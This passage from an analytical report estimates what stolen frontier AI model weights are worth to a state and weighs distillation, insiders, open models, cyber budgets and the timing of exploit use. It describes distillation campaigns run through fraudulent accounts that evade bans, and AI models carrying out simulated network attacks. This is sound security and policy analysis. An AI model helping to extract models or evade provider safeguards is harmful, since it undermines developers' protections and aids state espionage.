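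Cyber operations need far less compute. AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at a simulated network attack. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100-equivalent handles about 0.8 million tokens an hour, so an attempt that used all 100 million would take about 125 chip-hours. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.4% of China's estimated total, a state could make about 1,900 attempts a day. If the stolen model ran ten times slower, the state could still make about 190. A poorer state with 100 chips could make about 19 a day at the faster speed, more than most hacking teams could supervise closely.

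Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that cost $6.4 billion to build and has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. An eighth of that capacity would be enough for those 1,900 daily attempts, even though the site has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

AI research falls in between. A few thousand copies of a model could write code and propose experiments, but somebody has to run the experiments, and training new models takes China's best chips. ChinaTalk concludes that China may have plenty of computing power to run models but not enough to train the next generation quickly. A stolen model would therefore help a Chinese laboratory's research less than it helps research at the company that built it.

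Nevo said in the interview that a theft might give an attacker "years of advantage" over where it would otherwise have been. For a publicly sold model, this is hard to reconcile with a lag of about six months. He accepted that newer models would reduce the value of stolen weights in a strategic competition, but said he was mainly concerned about misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one appears.

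Once an open model can do the same harm, the thief gains nothing from having the stolen one, even though the world is no safer. An advantage lasting years is more plausible if the stolen model speeds up the research that produces its successors.

### Three valuations

Several of the most important assumptions in the next three calculations have no good evidence behind them. All three calculations exclude the cost of chips, because a state without a stolen model would use the same chips to run an open one.

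Suppose a state steals a publicly sold model and wants to run it on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Buying the same amount of use from the developer would cost about $50 million a month, based on the roughly $85 that AISI paid for each long run on a Claude model. If the state would pay three times that for use that nobody can monitor or cut off, the weights would be worth $150 million a month at the model's release. Suppose also that the model starts six months ahead of open models, that the benefit shrinks steadily with this lead, and that the state has the weights running two months after release. The benefit would by then be $100 million a month and would fall to zero over the next four months, for a total of $200 million.

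That is less than the $850 million expected cost in the base case, so the theft isn't worth attempting even if it is certain to succeed. If open models took a year to catch up, V would still be only about $625 million. At a 50% chance of success, V would have to be at least $1.7 billion for the theft to be worth attempting, which means the state would have to value private use at more than 25 times the developer's price. This result depends mainly on whether good substitutes exist. But if the state was about to spend $2 billion training an equivalent model, the theft would save it that amount and be worth attempting at any chance of success above 42.5%.

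**A withheld model with strong cyber abilities.** Suppose the state uses 10,000 H100-equivalents for the 1,900 attempts a day, and one attempt in 500 finds a new flaw or a way into a network that an open model would have missed. If each of these is worth $2 million, the model brings in about $230 million a month at first. Suppose also that the model is ten months ahead of open models, because the state steals it while the developer is still withholding it. If the monthly value falls steadily to zero over those ten months, V is about $1.15 billion.

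This result depends mostly on the fraction of attempts that produce something valuable, and nobody has published a figure for it. At one in 50, V would be $11.5 billion, and at one in 5,000 it would be $115 million. AISI's simulations can't establish the fraction, because real networks have defenders. The developer can lower it by letting defenders use the model first, so that they fix many flaws before a thief can exploit them. But $2 million is only an average, and access to a rival's military command network before a war could be worth more than everything else combined.

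Banerjee sees the most value in stealing an internal model that speeds up research. His hypothetical model makes AI research five times faster, and a country that stole it could leap ahead. Suppose a Chinese laboratory, with fewer chips for experiments, only doubles its speed compared with using its own best tools. In six months it would make progress that would otherwise take a year, so it would gain six months.

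The value of a month of progress is hard to estimate. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that Chinese companies have used distillation to close about half of an expected 13-month gap, and that this is like having four times as many chips. Buying that many more chips at Horinger's cost would take over $600 billion, or about $100 billion for each month gained. Nobody could sell China that many chips, and no state has shown that it would pay that much. If a month is instead worth $2 billion, about a third of what the Horinger site cost, then V is $12 billion.

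With Banerjee's fivefold speed-up, the gain would be 24 months and V would be $48 billion. With a 10% speed-up, the gain would be less than a month and V would be $1.2 billion. V depends most on the speed-up, then on the value of a month, which could be far higher if faster AI research led to faster military research. Pruet and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, which could expose nuclear submarines decades before their planned retirement. A government might refuse to put any ceiling on V because of possibilities like this.

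| Stolen model | V | Break-even chance of success in the base case | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly sold | $0.2 billion | None: not worth attempting | Good substitutes exist within about six months |
| Withheld, strong cyber abilities | $1.15 billion | 74% | One attempt in 500 produces something valuable |
| Internal, doubles research speed | $12 billion | 7% | The size of the speed-up |
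| Internal, five times research speed | $48 billion | 1.8% | The size of the speed-up |

If these numbers are roughly right, a laboratory's most valuable weights are those it has not released. It could give less protection to a model that is already on sale and about to be overtaken, and concentrate its strongest defences on the few machines and people that handle its newest internal model.

A foreign state can't measure the speed-up before it has the weights, so it has to rely on spies and the company's public statements. When a company tells investors that its models are transforming its own research, it also gives foreign intelligence services reason to think the weights are worth stealing.

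## Cheaper ways for a state to get the same capabilities

The value of stolen weights to a state, V, depends on what the state could get without stealing them. It could let its companies distil a capable model, recruit somebody who knows how to build one, download an open one or pay to develop its own. Each of these options lowers V, even if it delivers less than the weights would. A state may therefore decide not to steal a laboratory's weights for reasons unrelated to the laboratory's security.

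A Chinese company can distil a model while an intelligence service plans to steal its weights, because the two efforts don't need the same people. But the service has less reason to risk a theft if the company's model will soon be good enough.

### Distillation

Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Americans accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission.

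The most detailed official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI dated 8 September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, and that it significantly shortens development and cuts its cost.

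A government may know what its companies are doing without having ordered or paid for it. This hardly matters to its decision whether to steal weights, because the state benefits from better domestic models either way.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share is under 1%, surprisingly little for a company that supposedly depends on distillation, but the count covers only the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic detected.

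The 16 million exchanges cost about $1.2 million, assuming an average of 5,000 tokens per exchange and a price of $15 per million tokens, both of which are guesses. The expected cost of a theft in the base case was $850 million, so distillation would cost much less even if this estimate were too low by a factor of 100.

That leaves out the cost of training the new model. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing power for the final training run of its V3 model. The agencies call this figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. RAND cites analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Distillation is a cheap addition to an existing AI industry, but a country without one can't do much with it.

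In their advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only in August of that year. Later versions of V3 might explain part of this. The mismatch is a reason to be careful with the lists of models, but it casts little doubt on whether distillation happened, since Anthropic says it traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to senior Moonshot staff. However, Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it supports export controls on chips and has a commercial interest in explaining Chinese progress as copying.

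China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts on it, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate. The dispute is about the fraudulent accounts and broken terms of use, which the ministry's argument doesn't address.

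A distilled model imitates the original mainly in the areas that the requests covered. According to Anthropic, the three companies concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. The developer can also ban accounts and, as the agencies recommend, subtly alter its answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data. A thief with the weights has the whole model, avoids these problems, and could distil from the stolen copy as much as it liked.

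Distillation needs an original model that the copier can query, so it can't copy a model that the developer uses only internally. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September that Chinese developers distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", AP reports. This is too strong, because a company can add its own research to what it copies.

### Insiders and algorithmic insights

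An employee can get information that no customer can. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training and running large models. The case didn't concern model weights.

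Ding meanwhile started an AI company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated in November 2023, which mentions experience with Google's computing platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The document was a pitch, not evidence that he could have done so.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer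 Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stand, and Ding is appealing. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than twelve months in prison, NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports.

The case shows that one employee with ordinary access could take a large amount of valuable material without breaking into anything. It isn't evidence of what states do, but it shows how the link to a state can stay unproven even when the thief is known. A government needs less proof than a criminal court, however. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

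Ding took documents, but people also carry algorithmic insights in their heads, which is one reason RAND's 2026 study finds these insights harder to contain than weights. The 20 experts RAND consulted consistently named human intelligence (spying through people) as the most serious threat. They judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and former employees. These are opinions rather than counts of real thefts, but the Ding case fits them.

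Protecting insights against a top-tier state would disrupt a laboratory more than protecting its weights would. At the highest of RAND's five security levels for insights, researchers would work only in approved secure places, accept limits on their travel and perhaps live on site. Strict separation between projects would also make work difficult for researchers who need to combine ideas from several of them.

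Stolen insights can help a state with several generations of models, but unlike stolen weights, they are useful only if the state has the chips, data and engineers to train its own. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. If stolen insights put a Chinese laboratory a year ahead of where it would otherwise be, it could train a given model with about a third of the computing power. China's chip shortage is worse for training models than for running them, so this saving might be worth more to it than a stolen model. A state that couldn't train a frontier model would gain little unless it sold the insights to one that could.

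RAND suggests that a company that thinks its weights are a likelier target than its insights might reasonably aim for SL4 for the weights and only SL2, out of five levels, for the insights. SL2 is meant to defend against professionals who attack opportunistically. A state deterred by the defences around the weights could try to steal the less protected insights instead.

But insights don't always replace weights. Getting the insights could also make the weights more attractive, because a state that knows how a developer trained its model is better able to improve a stolen copy.

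### Open models and domestic development

A state can download an entire open model for almost nothing, but open models trail closed ones by a few months. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation that suggests this gap can be short even for abilities that developers withhold. They write that an American developer tested Z.ai's newest open model in September and found it comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. This is a second-hand account of one ability, from committees that regard Chinese models as a threat.

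Open models also pass on the benefits of distillation. Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. Any government can download Kimi K3, so Russia or Iran doesn't need a distillation campaign of its own. However, the House committees write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, V would rise for every state that relies on them, and American laboratories would face more motivated attackers.

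Domestic development gives a state a model it controls and engineers who can build the next one. It is slow, and it needs the training chips that US export controls restrict. China still supports its developers with state investment funds and subsidised computing power, according to the House committees. Once a government has paid for a domestic model, theft can't save it that money, and its only reason to steal is that the frontier model is more capable.

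### How substitutes change the decision

Good substitutes can deter a theft even if security doesn't improve. The withheld cyber model in the earlier valuation was worth $1.15 billion to a thief, assuming its advantage over open models lasted ten months. If an open model catches up after five months and nothing else changes, V falls to about $575 million. That is less than the $850 million expected cost of an attempt, so the theft isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to succeed.

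Restricting a substitute has the opposite effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model on sale would be worth $5 billion to a state. The state's companies can get 80% of that value through distillation at a cost of $100 million, for a net benefit of $3.9 billion. Stealing the weights would add only $1.1 billion, which is V. If the developer gets better at blocking distillation, so that it yields 40% of the value and costs $300 million, V triples to $3.3 billion. The last column uses the costs from the base case.

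| Distillation | Net benefit to the state | V | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works well | $3.9 billion | $1.1 billion | 77% |
| Partly blocked | $1.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 26% |
| Impossible | None | $5 billion | 17% |

A state with a 50% chance of stealing the weights would not try while distillation works well, but it would try once the developer had partly blocked distillation. To deter the state again, the developer would have to cut the theft's chance of success to about a quarter. Withholding the model from sale puts the state in the last row unless a good open model is available, because nobody can distil a model they can't use.

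Blocking distillation can still be the right decision even if it leads the state to attempt theft, because the state may gain less on average. While distillation works well, the state gets abilities worth $4 billion. After partial blocking, it attempts theft, with a 50% chance of getting abilities worth $5 billion, and otherwise falls back on distillation worth $2 billion, for an average of $3.5 billion. If the laboratory also cuts the chance of success to 25%, the state doesn't attempt theft and gets only the $2 billion from distillation.

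With these numbers, partial blocking gives the state more than before only if its chance of stealing the weights is between 67% and 77%. Below that range, theft fails too often to make up for the lost distillation, and above it, the state would have attempted the theft anyway. A laboratory with badly protected weights could be inside that range, which is a reason to improve weight security before blocking the alternatives, or at least at the same time.

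Having other ways to get the same capabilities probably does least to deter a state from stealing an internal model that speeds up research, because the state's main alternatives are insiders and its own laboratories.

### Whether attackers switch

In these examples the state moves to theft as soon as another route becomes worse. The evidence for switching is much narrower and mostly concerns moves from one way of distilling to another.

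Anthropic reports that when it bans one fraudulent account, another takes its place. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies that move their requests automatically to another provider when one blocks them. OpenAI told the House select committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its restrictions, according to Just Security, a US website on law and national security. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

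Moonshot is the clearest case. Anthropic publicly accused it in February 2026 and said that Anthropic was strengthening its own defences. Fable 5 came out in June, and the agencies say that Moonshot extracted data from it for Kimi K3, which appeared in July. If they are right, neither the public accusation nor better detection had stopped Moonshot from extracting data, so it had no need to look for another method.

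The evidence of a switch from one route to another is weaker. Anthropic argues that distillation lets Chinese laboratories get around export controls, and some may well distil more because they lack chips. But distillation saves money even for a company with plenty of chips, and Anthropic adds that distilling at scale needs advanced chips too. Nobody can tell from the number of exchanges how much of this activity the controls caused.

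No public evidence shows a state turning to weight theft because distillation became harder. The switch would also involve different organisations. A company that loses its accounts can open new ones the same day, but it usually can't carry out an OC5 operation. Its government would have to notice the problem, decide that the lost abilities mattered and assign the theft to an intelligence service that already had other targets. The state's response would probably be slower and less certain than in the example.

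Laboratories could check their own records for evidence that blocking distillation makes theft more attractive. If it does, attempts to reach the systems that hold the weights should increase in the months after a large round of account bans, or after a developer announces a model that it won't sell. An increase wouldn't prove that blocking distillation was the cause, since announcing a model could attract thieves by itself.

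## The money, skilled people and tools an operation uses up

In the base case, one theft attempt costs $0.2 billion in money and staff time (C) and puts tools worth $0.3 billion (B) at risk. Both numbers are made up. Budgets and past operations help show whether they are about the right size, but none of this evidence is about AI weights, and nearly all the public budget figures are American.

### What the state has already paid for

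Adding up the price of everything an attack requires can overstate what a state would spend, because the state may already own some of it. RAND gives the example of a $500,000 estimate for buying or developing a way to run code on someone else's computer through the Chrome browser. That could be about right for a criminal starting from nothing, but too high for an intelligence service that already has the tool.

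The American budget gives an idea of what a state spends to maintain its cyber forces. RAND cites at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training. The $3.7 billion was a request to Congress that covered both defensive and offensive operations, according to Joint Base San Antonio's *$718.3 billion defense budget request focuses on threats*. The Pentagon's request for cyberspace operations rose to $5.4 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025), and to $7.7 billion for 2027, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Of the 2027 request, $4.1 billion would go to Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, and the rest to other organisations, including the NSA. The share that pays for breaking into foreign networks isn't public.

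Staff cost much more than tools. Defense News describes a request from around 2020 for $2.2 billion to support Cyber Command's 133 operational teams, or about $16.5 million a year for each team, and $238.6 million to develop new capabilities. The Congressional Research Service gives $1.3 billion for the same force in 2026, or about $10 million a team if the number of teams hasn't changed. The two figures probably cover different expenses.

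At the higher price, five teams targeting a laboratory for two years would cost $165 million, close to the $0.2 billion in the base case. But the state would pay those teams even without this operation. The operation might add a few million dollars to the state's spending, for servers, travel and other purchases. The rest of the $165 million roughly measures the value of the other work the teams could have done.

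A state may also already have some of the access it needs. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden described GENIE, a $652 million American project that broke into foreign networks and left hidden software, or implants, on computers and routers (The Japan Times' *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013) reprints the Washington Post's account). The project was expected to control at least 85,000 implants by the end of that year, according to NDTV's *US conducted 231 'offensive cyber operations' in 2011* (2013). That works out to less than $8,000 an implant, though the true cost is probably higher because the implants would have built up over several years' budgets. An intelligence service with that many implants might already be inside one of a laboratory's suppliers.

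The attack on the software company SolarWinds shows how an operation that uses a lot of resources can need few more for each additional victim. Attackers whom American officials linked to Russia exploited SolarWinds' network management software and other products to enter nine federal agencies and 100 private companies. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate committee that the work had taken "at least a thousand very skilled, capable engineers", according to Washington Technology's *Supply chain hack took a thousand engineers to pull off* (2021). Microsoft estimated this number from the engineering steps involved. Nobody outside the operation has counted the people, and a software company has some reason to portray its customers' attackers as formidable.

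If Smith was right about the number of engineers, and each worked on the campaign for a year at a cost of $200,000, it would have cost $200 million. That is less than $2 million for each of the 109 victims listed in Defense One's *Tech exec to Congress* (2021). Adding another victim would have cost even less. A laboratory that uses the same software as everyone else can therefore be cheap to attack even when the tool used to break in was expensive.

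### Money or skilled people

A great power has the money for such an operation. Spending RAND's $1 billion ceiling for OC5 evenly over three years would take, each year, about 4% of the Pentagon's 2027 budget request for cyberspace operations.

Experts are harder to find. Katherine Sutton, who oversees cyber policy at the Pentagon, told Congress that the department has had trouble recruiting people with the right aptitude and keeping its best operators when private companies pay much more (*Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*, 2026). General Joshua Rudd said that the teams he commands at Cyber Command meet their readiness standards but are "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment" (*Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, 2026). His command already controls nearly $4 billion of the budget.

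Both were speaking to committees that influence their budgets, so they had a reason to emphasise shortages. But in defending the plan, Sutton said she expected more from deeper skills and more time at the keyboard than from "simply expanding the size of the force", according to MeriTalk. This fits a shortage of experts better than a general shortage of staff.

When a state decides whether to steal a particular set of weights, its limit is the number of experts it already has. Open models may catch up with those weights within about six months, and the state can't train an elite operator in that time at any price. Over ten years, more money could probably fix a shortage of experts, because a government that struggles to keep its operators could pay them more or hire contractors.

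China may have more skilled people to spare. RAND infers a Chinese workforce of more than 175,000 hackers from testimony by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI. Smith's thousand engineers would be 0.6% of that. But Wray was addressing a committee that sets his budget, and his testimony doesn't establish how many of those hackers could break into a well-defended laboratory. Rudd adds that China's cyber forces can draw on its defence, cybersecurity and information technology industries. Beijing can therefore add skilled people quickly, which Washington may find harder to do.

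### What a top-priority operation displaces

RAND's OC5 class allows for about 1,000 experts working for years. If a state had 5,000 operators who together carried out 150 ordinary operations a year, assigning 1,000 of them to target a laboratory for two years would displace 60 operations. The figures of 5,000 and 150 are invented, though RAND says that the top nations can manage more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

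If each displaced operation would have been worth $10 million, the opportunity cost is $600 million. Using that as C in the base case raises the break-even chance of success from 8.5% to 12.5%. At $50 million each, C is $3 billion and the break-even chance is 36.5%. The opportunity cost would deter a state that thinks it has a 50% chance of success only if each displaced operation were worth at least about $73 million.

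A sensible agency would drop its least valuable work first, so the average overstates what it gives up for a small operation. It is hard to know how soon it would run out of low-value work. American agencies carried out 231 offensive operations in 2011, nearly three-quarters of them against top-priority targets, according to the leaked documents described in a Washington Post report that Kelly quotes in *Disclosed*. That leaves about 60 lower-priority operations. If the agencies had needed to drop 60 operations to free people for one large project, they would have used up nearly all of these, and any further cuts would have had to come from operations against targets such as the governments of Iran or North Korea.

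The count of 231 operations is an imperfect guide to espionage. RAND calls them "cyber operations", but the American definition of an offensive operation covers manipulating, disrupting or destroying information and computers, so the count leaves out ordinary spying. A newer figure is even less useful because it comes without a definition of a mission. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, reports that Pentagon witnesses claimed more than 8,000 missions in 2025. American activity may have grown 35-fold, or the Pentagon may now be counting smaller jobs.

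North Korea is unusual because part of its opportunity cost can be measured in dollars. Its hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to an industry estimate that Sutton cites. If a tenth of those hackers spent a year stealing weights instead, the government would give up about $200 million. That is a quarter to a half of the $400 million to $800 million that it allegedly spends on cyber operations, according to a defector's account that RAND cites.

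The opportunity cost depends heavily on how well the laboratory defends itself. An ordinary operation might displace one or two others, at a cost of perhaps $20 million on the lower of the two values used here. If the laboratory can defeat ordinary operations, the state must mount an OC5 operation or none, and C rises to $600 million or more. Defence probably raises the attacker's cost most at this point, because the state has to take its best people off its most important targets. Raising C further would require work that even 1,000 experts couldn't finish in two years.

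### The price of a burned tool

B is the price of capability burn, the loss of tools and access when a victim discovers an operation.

| What the state loses | What replacing it takes | What keeps the loss down |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw | Finding another flaw and writing code that works reliably | Other victims may be slow to install the fix |
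| An implant | Rewriting it until security products no longer recognise it | The old version may have been near retirement |
| Access to a network or supplier | Finding another way in, often over months | The victim might soon have replaced the system anyway |
| An agent inside the company | Recruiting someone new and waiting for them to gain trust | The agent might soon have changed jobs |

If a replacement costs $10 million and lasts two years, losing a tool that had six months left costs the state about $2.5 million. The state also misses opportunities while it builds the new tool, though very few if it has a spare ready.

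These amounts look small next to the $0.3 billion in the base case. The loss becomes large mainly when the state uses the same tool in many places. Suppose an implant also gives access to 20 other networks, each worth $10 million to the state, and the laboratory's investigators publish enough for the other victims to find the implant. The state would then lose $200 million of access, even though the tool itself would cost only $10 million to rebuild.

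A careful service would build separate tools for attacking the laboratory. According to RAND, the most advanced operations have dedicated teams that tailor their research to each target. Separate tools lower B but raise C, because building them takes up experts' time. The state will either build separate tools or risk its shared ones, whichever uses up fewer resources, so adding the resources spent on separate tools to the full loss of shared ones would count the same protection twice.

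The victim's response to a discovery also affects whether the attacker can reuse its tools. American cyber teams carried out more than two dozen missions in 2025 to search foreign partners' networks for intruders, and Rudd says that such missions often end with the public release of malware samples. Once security companies have a sample, they can look for the same tool on other networks. If a laboratory quietly removes an intruder to avoid embarrassment, the attacker can keep using the tool against other targets.

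A tool keeps some of its value after it becomes public. Axelrod and Iliev cite a 2012 study in which about 30% of disclosed software flaws still had no fix after a month. They also argue that China could continue its espionage despite frequent discovery because many targets hadn't kept up with fixes for known flaws. More recently, Sutton described two Chinese state-sponsored groups, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, that stayed in American networks after investigators discovered them. So the $0.3 billion figure seems more likely to be too high than too low, unless a single discovery exposes many other operations.

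### When to spend a good tool

Axelrod and Iliev give a formula for deciding whether to risk a good tool on the current target or save it for a better one. They assume that the state knows the current stakes, meaning what it would gain by using the tool this year, but knows only how likely each level of stakes is next year. Its best policy is to use the tool whenever the stakes reach a set threshold.

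In the formula, stealth, S, is the chance that the tool will still work next year if the state uses it now, and persistence, P, is the same chance if the state leaves it unused. Let q be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year and G the average gain when they do. A gain next year counts for only w times as much as the same gain today. The value of owning the tool, R, is then

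R = q × (G + w × S × R) + (1 − q) × w × P × R

(The original uses V for this value, which here stands for the weights.) The first part covers years when the state uses the tool, takes the gain and keeps the tool with probability S. The second part covers years when it waits and keeps the tool with probability P. Collecting the terms in R gives

R = q × G ÷ [1 − w × P + q × w × (P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. Each year's stakes are the number rolled, and w is 0.9. If a tool has a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4, and the state uses it on a roll of 3 or more, then q is two-thirds and G is 4.5. The top of the fraction is therefore 3 and the bottom is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so R is about 5.77.

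The stakes of international events are less even than the numbers on a die, with a few events mattering far more than the rest, so the paper suggests replacing the stakes with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The next table applies the formula to both sets of stakes.

| Roll on which the state uses the tool | Value with stakes of 1 to 6 | Value with stakes of 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Any roll | 5.47 | 16.41 |
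| 2 or more | 5.75 | 17.82 |
| 3 or more | 5.77 | 19.23 |
| 4 or more | 5.43 | 20.29 |
| 5 or more | 4.58 | 20.00 |
| Only 6 | 2.94 | 15.69 |

With even stakes the state should act on a 3, and with uneven stakes it should wait for a 4. The formula also gives the expected loss from using the tool. Use lowers the tool's chance of surviving the year from P to S, so the state loses w × (P − S) × R on average. In the uneven game this is 0.9 × 0.4 × 20.29, or about 7.3. A target worth 4 doesn't justify that loss, one worth 8 barely does, and one worth 32 is worth more than four times the loss.

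Suppose each unit is $10 million, so that the tool's ordinary targets are worth between $10 million and $320 million, and using it costs the state about $73 million in lost future value. If there is a 2% chance each year that another target like the weights appears, that cost roughly doubles to $159 million, which is still about a thirtieth of the $5 billion expected gain from the theft in the base case.

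The earlier valuation put the weights of a model already on sale at $0.2 billion, so the expected gain from trying to steal them is only $100 million at a 50% chance of success. A state that hopes for a better target should save this tool for it and either use a less valuable one here or not try to steal the weights.

By the same logic, Axelrod and Iliev warn that a defender shouldn't judge its vulnerability by the attacks it sees when the stakes are low, because the attacker may be saving its best tools. A laboratory that has faced only ordinary intrusions while selling ordinary models can't conclude that nobody could mount a better attack.

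The formula treats each year's stakes as independent of the last year's, but an AI model loses value within months and its successor may be worth more. A state with only one good tool might therefore save it for the successor. With the numbers above, next year's model would have to be worth about 2.8 times as much as this year's to justify waiting. That is plausible, since the earlier valuations were $12 billion for a model that doubles research speed and $48 billion for one that multiplies it by five. But if the first break-in gives the state lasting access, it could take both models and would have no reason to wait.

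### Holding tools back for war

An intelligence service may want to keep its best tools for a war, when they could save lives or decide a battle. It might therefore judge that no laboratory's weights are worth losing them for. Whether it would be right depends on how likely war is and whether the tools would still work by then.

An unused tool with a persistence of 0.8 a year has a 33% chance of surviving five years and an 11% chance of surviving ten. Some tools may last longer, since Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that only 3% to 5% of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers were independently rediscovered over three years. That suggests a persistence of at least 0.98 a year, although it ignores flaws that disappear when the vendor rewrites the software for other reasons. Axelrod and Iliev also report that attacks using zero-days, flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know of or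 hasn't fixed, lasted 312 days on average. If the risk of discovery is the same every day, the stealth of such a tool is about 0.31 a year.

The next table shows how much a tool must be worth in a war before the state should hold it back rather than risk it for an expected gain of $5 billion. It assumes that the tool has no other use and that w is still 0.9.

| Chance of war each year | Persistence 0.8, stealth 0.4 | Persistence 0.98, stealth 0.31 |
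|---|---|---|
| 2% | $204 billion | $56 billion |
| 10% | $49 billion | $17 billion |

The objection is weak if war is unlikely and tools don't last. It is much stronger for a state that expects war soon and has a durable tool, because $17 billion doesn't seem an absurd value for a tool that could keep an enemy's fleet in port for a week. The required wartime value falls in proportion to the expected gain from the theft, so if that gain were $0.5 billion, the last figure in the table would be $1.7 billion.

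China appears to use cyber operations to prepare for war. Sutton says its cyber strategy now focuses on placing disruptive capabilities in critical American infrastructure, where they could delay a military deployment. Access to a port's computers doesn't help anyone copy weights, so China doesn't have to choose between keeping that access and stealing weights. But the two operations compete for flaws in software that ports and laboratories both use, and for the few experts who find them.

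Governments also use resources earlier than the formula recommends. In 2010, China, which supplied 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, stopped exporting them after Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but other countries then invested in their own production so that China couldn't use the threat again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved the embargo for a more important dispute. This case is about trade rather than hacking, but leaders who gave up such a durable advantage for one captain might not insist on saving an exploit for a war that may never happen.

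### How AI changes these costs

Most of these figures predate AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws. The Pentagon has begun to spend on such systems. Cyber Command requested $138 million for AI in cyber operations, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The 2,660% increase implies that it had about $5 million the year before, and the new sum is still less than 2% of the request for cyberspace operations.

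AI can make some of the labour much cheaper. A human expert would need about 20 hours for AISI's simulated 32-step attack, which would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour. A long run on a Claude model costs about $85, so a model that completed the attack once in 23 tries would cost about as much per success as the expert. This comparison favours the AI because nobody defends AISI's simulated networks. In a real laboratory, any of the 22 failures could set off an alarm, so using AI might lower C but raise the state's chance of being detected.

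Open models can cheaply replace tools that don't last, but it is less clear that they can replace a service's best ones. GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each, one five-hundredth of the Chrome figure that RAND uses as an example, but they stop working once users install the update. Kimi K3 failed the hardest Chrome tests. Closed models such as Mythos Preview may already be better at replacing tools.

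AI could also increase what a service gives up when it diverts skilled people. Sutton wants AI to take over work in lower-risk areas so that operators can concentrate on tasks that need rare skills. Suppose this doubles the number of ordinary operations each person can carry out, but an OC5 operation still needs 1,000 people for two years. Using them against a laboratory would then displace 120 operations instead of 60. The extra operations would probably be worth less, since a service attacks its best targets first, but the service would still give up more than before. If AI also halves the staff needed for the OC5 operation, the number displaced returns to 60.

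Tools may stop working sooner because defenders can use AI to look for the flaws they exploit. Axelrod and Iliev made a similar argument in 2014 about the growing market for zero-days. They predicted that with more effort spent searching for flaws, each tool would sell for less and stay usable for less time, and that owners would use their tools sooner and for smaller stakes.

Under their formula, in the uneven game with units of $10 million, using a tool with a persistence of 0.98 and a stealth of 0.31 loses the state about $151 million in future value, so the state should wait for a target worth at least $160 million. If AI cuts persistence to 0.5 and stealth to 0.25, the loss falls to $32 million and the threshold to $40 million. These lower values are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how far AI has reduced either one. But the example suggests that faster discovery of flaws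 makes states less reluctant to risk their tools, because it reduces one of the costs that might have deterred them.

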